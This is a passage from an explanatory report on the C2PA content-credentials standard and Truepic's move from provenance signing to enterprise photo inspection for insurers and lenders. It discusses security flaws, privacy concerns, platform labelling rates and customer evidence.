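Forged credentials are a more serious objection than lost ones because they make fakes more convincing. Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team included a National Security Agency employee, concluded in April 2026 that the standard did not meet its own security goals. They could replace the timestamp on a signed image without the checking software detecting the change. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the signed part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can remove sensitive details later. The researchers used this gap to insert a false location. In another case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it.

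Golaszewski and colleagues considered the idea promising but advised against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their findings partly support McGregor's sales pitch, since careful handling of keys and devices makes false signatures less likely. But Truepic controlled only the signing. If a reader's software doesn't check for revoked certificates, it will accept signatures made with a stolen key, however well Truepic protected the others.

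In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed that an attacker who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign a fabricated image, even though the signing key never leaves the secure hardware. Google said a fix was not feasible. Buchanan attacked Google's system, not Truepic's, but his result suggests that a secure chip alone is not enough protection.

The privacy objection is that credentials reveal too much, since they can include a photographer's location and identity. The World Privacy Forum found that users can remove some of this information but not all of it, and that products built on the standard may override its privacy guidance. The coalition's own assessment of possible harms includes misuse of the system by governments. Boltz feared that an authoritarian state could use the data to identify people who film repression.

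Truepic's answer was to make credentials on real photos optional. Ibrahim told senators in 2023 that they should be off by default, and that people should be able to switch them on in a phone's camera as they would portrait mode. This protects someone working alone, but people are less free to refuse when others expect a signature. The World Privacy Forum pointed out that the absence of credentials can count against a picture. In August 2026, Masnick described on the site Techdirt a scenario from WITNESS in which a film-maker wants to leak footage anonymously. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she gave her name when she installed it.

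### Adoption in late 2026

AI companies have adopted the standard fastest. OpenAI began attaching credentials to images in February 2024, Google's Gemini followed in 2025, and Grok, Claude and Mistral's assistant followed in 2026. The regulation that McGregor expected has also arrived. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. The law doesn't require C2PA, so companies can use watermarks or other signals instead.

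Social media platforms now use provenance signals, but inconsistently. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards, so if someone downloads a labelled picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may have no signal to read. Experts also identified deepfakes among posts on sensitive subjects. These had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them.

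This is still an improvement on 2023, when McGregor could not name a major platform that displayed credentials. An earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that YouTube labelled about half of AI uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different AI tools, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

The standard has spread furthest in labelling AI images, while most real photos still carry no credentials, a gap Axios raised with McGregor in 2023. Google's camera app began signing photos on Pixel phones in September 2025, and the Chinese phone maker Vivo followed a month later. Pixels run on Google's own chips, so their credentials did not come from Truepic's work with Qualcomm. Sony, Leica and Canon sell cameras that can sign pictures, but by 2026 no dedicated camera had passed the coalition's certification programme.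 Apple published its own approach to verified photography in September 2026.

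## The turn to business verification since 2025

In early 2025 Truepic announced that it would "focus exclusively" on verification for enterprises through Truepic Vision. The announcement, a blog post titled *Verifying reality for the Enterprise market*, is unsigned and undated, but Truepic probably published it around February. In November 2024, Qualcomm (2024) still described Truepic as selling both Vision and an enterprise version of the C2PA standard. The post mentions recent fraud warnings, which the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, issued in late 2024. It also names Samsung and Cloudflare as adopters of the standard, and both announced their support at the start of 2025.

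The post directed anyone who wanted to implement C2PA to the coalition's free specification. Truepic said Vision would stay compatible with the standard but did not explain what would happen to customers such as OpenAI that used its signing service and certificates. By late 2026, Truepic's homepage promoted only Vision.

### Why Truepic stopped selling the standard

Truepic argued that the future of C2PA was open source, because companies such as OpenAI, YouTube and LinkedIn were already building the specification into their products. It reported an "unprecedented surge" in demand from businesses that needed to know whether a customer's photo was real. It also cited Deloitte for more than $12 billion in losses from "AI-driven fraud" by the end of 2023, which probably overstates the role of AI. In *Digital Authenticity Can Power Economic Growth*, Ibrahim (2025) used Deloitte's $12.3 billion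 figure for American fraud losses in general, which generative AI might push to $40 billion by 2027.

The commercial reason is more convincing, because Truepic's comparison of itself with Red Hat is weak. Many of Red Hat's customers are businesses that would rather not maintain an operating system themselves. But the companies that matter most to a provenance standard make phones, browsers and AI models, and they employ many security engineers. Truepic had also advertised being the first to support version 2.0 of the standard, but that advantage lasts only until the free tools support it too.

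Google did not use a specialist supplier to authenticate photos on the Pixel 10. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how the phone's camera app signs every photo. Google designed the phone's processor and runs the certificate authority. It also built in a secure clock, separate from the one the user can change, so the phone can timestamp photos without an internet connection. The camera app achieved the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme. Sherif Hanna had previously been a vice-president at Truepic, so Google had some of Truepic's expertise as well as its own.

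Google issues a new certificate for every photo so that nobody can link two photos by their signing key. McGregor had hoped to charge a fraction of a penny for each such certificate, but Google includes them with the phone. Google also invited other developers to use the same Android security tools.

The Pixel 10 came out months after Truepic changed course, so it can't have prompted the decision. But McGregor had reason to expect a product like it. According to C2PA's *News*, Google had announced in February 2024 that it was joining the coalition's steering committee, where Truepic already had a seat.

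Truepic might still have supported itself by selling to smaller customers. Let's Encrypt has given away website certificates since 2015, yet other firms still sell certificates and support to large businesses. C2PA (2026) reported that thousands of companies and organisations were implementing the standard and contributing to it, and few of them have Google's resources. But Adobe's software is free to them too, and the companies with the most pictures to sign are generally best able to do the work themselves. A modest support business looks possible, but it probably would not satisfy investors who had put in $26 million in 2021.

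### The 2025 Qualcomm agreement

Truepic still did some infrastructure work. On 24 September 2025, Truepic (2025) announced that Qualcomm would include its media library in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a chip for expensive phones. The library is code that signs pictures and reads the credentials on existing ones. McGregor said the deal would bring Content Credentials to "billions of devices worldwide".

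That is very unlikely for one chip. The industry sells only a little over a billion smartphones a year, and most use other chips. Phone makers and app developers also have to decide to use the library. The 2023 demonstration on an earlier Snapdragon had the same limitation, although phone makers now have less work because the code comes with the chip.

The agreement fits an exclusive focus on enterprises better than it first appears to. Truepic had worked with Qualcomm for five years, so much of the work was presumably already done, and distributing through Qualcomm means Truepic doesn't have to supply each phone maker separately. The announcement included no price, so it is unclear whether Truepic earns much from the library.

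Truepic may also still help run C2PA. C2PA (2024) listed it on the steering committee in September 2024, and Truepic called itself a member in the Qualcomm announcement a year later. Its position since then is unconfirmed. When C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined the committee, it did not list the other members. C2PA's news page had no notice of Truepic leaving by the end of that month, but this is weak evidence that it stayed, because the page also has no notice of Twitter or Arm leaving, and both were on the committee in 2021 but missing from the 2024 list.

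### How an inspection works

Suppose a homeowner makes a warranty claim for a broken water heater. The warranty company sends an invitation, for example by email, that opens Truepic's camera on the homeowner's phone. The homeowner then has to take specific pictures on the spot, such as the serial number label, the heater and the outside of the house.

Truepic checks the time, the location and whether someone has tampered with the phone, and looks for signs that the picture has been manipulated. Truepic (2026) reported more than 50 checks, compared with more than 20 in the first generation of Controlled Capture. The company then seals the results cryptographically and sends them to the warranty company.

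Until 2026, someone at the company had to open each photo and copy out the details. A feature called AI Analysis now does this. In the water heater example in Truepic's *Introducing AI Analysis*, the AI reads the serial number, identifies the product and reports "No visible issues" with 100% confidence. It explains each finding, cites the photo or text that supports it, and adds a warning if the finding is uncertain. Truepic says the AI does not view metadata, so the checks on time and place must happen separately.

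Truepic says a reviewer then compares the findings with the photos and makes the final decision. But businesses can also let "clean submissions" through automatically, so a person may see only the doubtful ones. The phone-case maker OtterBox, for example, can advance legitimate claims without waiting for anyone to look at the photos.

Truepic advertises Vision as a way to verify existence, condition, possession and ownership. A water heater that no longer heats can look normal, so a finding of "No visible issues" doesn't establish that it works. A photo of the serial number doesn't show who bought the heater, and proof of ownership usually has to come from documents. AI Analysis can read documents too, but Truepic's announcement includes no error rate for any of its findings.

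### Evidence from customers

Most of the published results concern speed. On Truepic's homepage, *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions*, a manager at Ford's warranty business credits Vision with cutting on-site inspections, which had taken 24 to 48 hours, by 24%. The manager gives no starting number or period, so the size of the saving is unclear. OtterBox used Vision for more than 100,000 warranty claims in under four months, and its customers took less than a minute on average to open the camera and submit their photos. Ibrahim wrote that authenticated images had cut processing times by nearly 70% in car warranties and waits by nearly 80% in business credentialing, but he did not name the studies behind these figures.

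There is less evidence on fraud. Ryan Rosett, the co-chief executive of a lender, says on the homepage that his company has detected fraud "multiple times" and cancelled the deals. Ibrahim described fraud networks that had reused old images to file thousands of false car-warranty claims. Requiring a new photo should stop this, but a fraudster could keep the broken part and photograph it again for the next claim.

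Truepic also reports that 80% of inspections are completed. The rest may include fraudsters who gave up when asked for live photos and honest customers who found the process annoying or couldn't get it to work. Truepic does not break down the unfinished inspections by cause, so it is unclear whether the process mostly stops fraudsters or honest customers.

### The Risk Network and "visual risk"

Truepic's Risk Network is meant to catch people who try the same fraud repeatedly. Truepic (2025) announced it on 25 September 2025, initially for financial institutions. For example, when Vision flags someone who faked a phone's location to invent a shop and apply for a business loan, the lender can share the warning with other members. Another member that receives an application with the same pattern of device and data signals then gets an immediate alert. Joining is optional, and Truepic says it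 anonymises the data.

Sharing makes sense because several lenders together may see a pattern where one would see only a single odd application. But the network's value depends on how many institutions join, and the announcement named none. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, argued in the announcement that information sharing was essential, but he also advises Truepic. Sharing can spread mistakes too, because a false alarm at one lender could reach all the others and count against an honest applicant or the next owner of a second-hand phone. The announcement didn't explain how anyone could challenge a warning.

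McGregor said the aim was to help enterprises "mitigate visual risk". He did not define the term, but he seems to mean the risk that a business will lend or pay out money because of a misleading picture. He argued that criminals were increasingly using devices and AI "to scale deception". In Truepic (2026), the January announcement of Kerry Cooper's appointment, he extended the argument to retailers and manufacturers, saying they faced "unprecedented pressure" from AI-driven fraud.

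Truepic makes its case most fully in *Visual risk is growing*, an unsigned post from about August 2025. The company again argues that pictures should be authenticated at capture, because criminals will choose AI tools that add no labels. The post gives an estimate of $308 billion a year for American insurance fraud, but this covers every kind of insurance and includes many frauds that don't involve photos. The $34 billion that Stack cited in 2017 for property and casualty claims is closer to Truepic's market, though still too broad.

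Insurers seem worried about AI-assisted fraud. Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026) reported warnings from executives at an industry conference that AI-generated claims were outpacing their defences. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, cited a report by the insurance data company Verisk in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. Verisk offers Truepic's inspections through its own software, so it has some commercial interest in these findings.

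Insurers can also wrongly dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, has raised this concern (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). As in Syria, a record made when the footage is captured would help honest people answer such doubts.

### Detection inside Truepic Vision

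Truepic now advertises that Vision "flags signs of manipulation for review". Vision was already running such checks on pictures from its own camera when McGregor dismissed detection in 2021, so this does not revise his position.

In October 2026 Ibrahim was still "skeptical" that AI would become smart enough to detect visual deception. He wanted AI systems that make important decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, to use only authenticated pictures.

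AI Analysis is more of a departure. It can look for "inconsistencies between stated facts and visible evidence", such as a car with collision damage whose owner blames hail. This tests the claimant's story, which a signature cannot do, and it might catch some staged scenes. Truepic now relies on AI to interpret pictures while still doubting that AI can authenticate them. Those positions are consistent, but the AI could still mislead an insurer by misreading the damage in an authentic photo.

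### Truepic in late 2026

McGregor is still chief executive, and Truepic now describes its mission as building "the definitive enterprise tool for verifying reality in the AI era". It increasingly reaches customers through software they already use. Truepic's *Newsroom* lists 2026 agreements with Verisk, the Canadian insurance supplier ISB, and Cotality, whose software serves mortgage and construction lenders. Claims staff can order a Truepic inspection from within Verisk's programs. Truepic again depends on larger companies, as it did when it needed phone makers to adopt its technology. But insurers have a direct reason to pay for inspections, because false claims cost them money.

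Truepic is also looking beyond insurance and lending. In product recalls, a customer may have to photograph a destroyed item to get a refund, and AI Analysis can check those photos. Ibrahim noted that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had asked for information about faked images in recall claims.

On its homepage, Truepic claims more than 300 inspection teams and over 100 million verified photos and videos. The OtterBox announcement of August 2026 put the number of photos and videos at "hundreds of millions", and Truepic has not explained the difference. The lower figure is safer, but neither shows how much money the company makes.

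Truepic's competitors have changed along with its business. In September 2026, Truepic's *News, insights, and more* featured a buyer's guide that compared the company with five suppliers of vehicle inspection technology: iDVI, Circuitry.ai, Inspektlabs, PAVE and UVeye.
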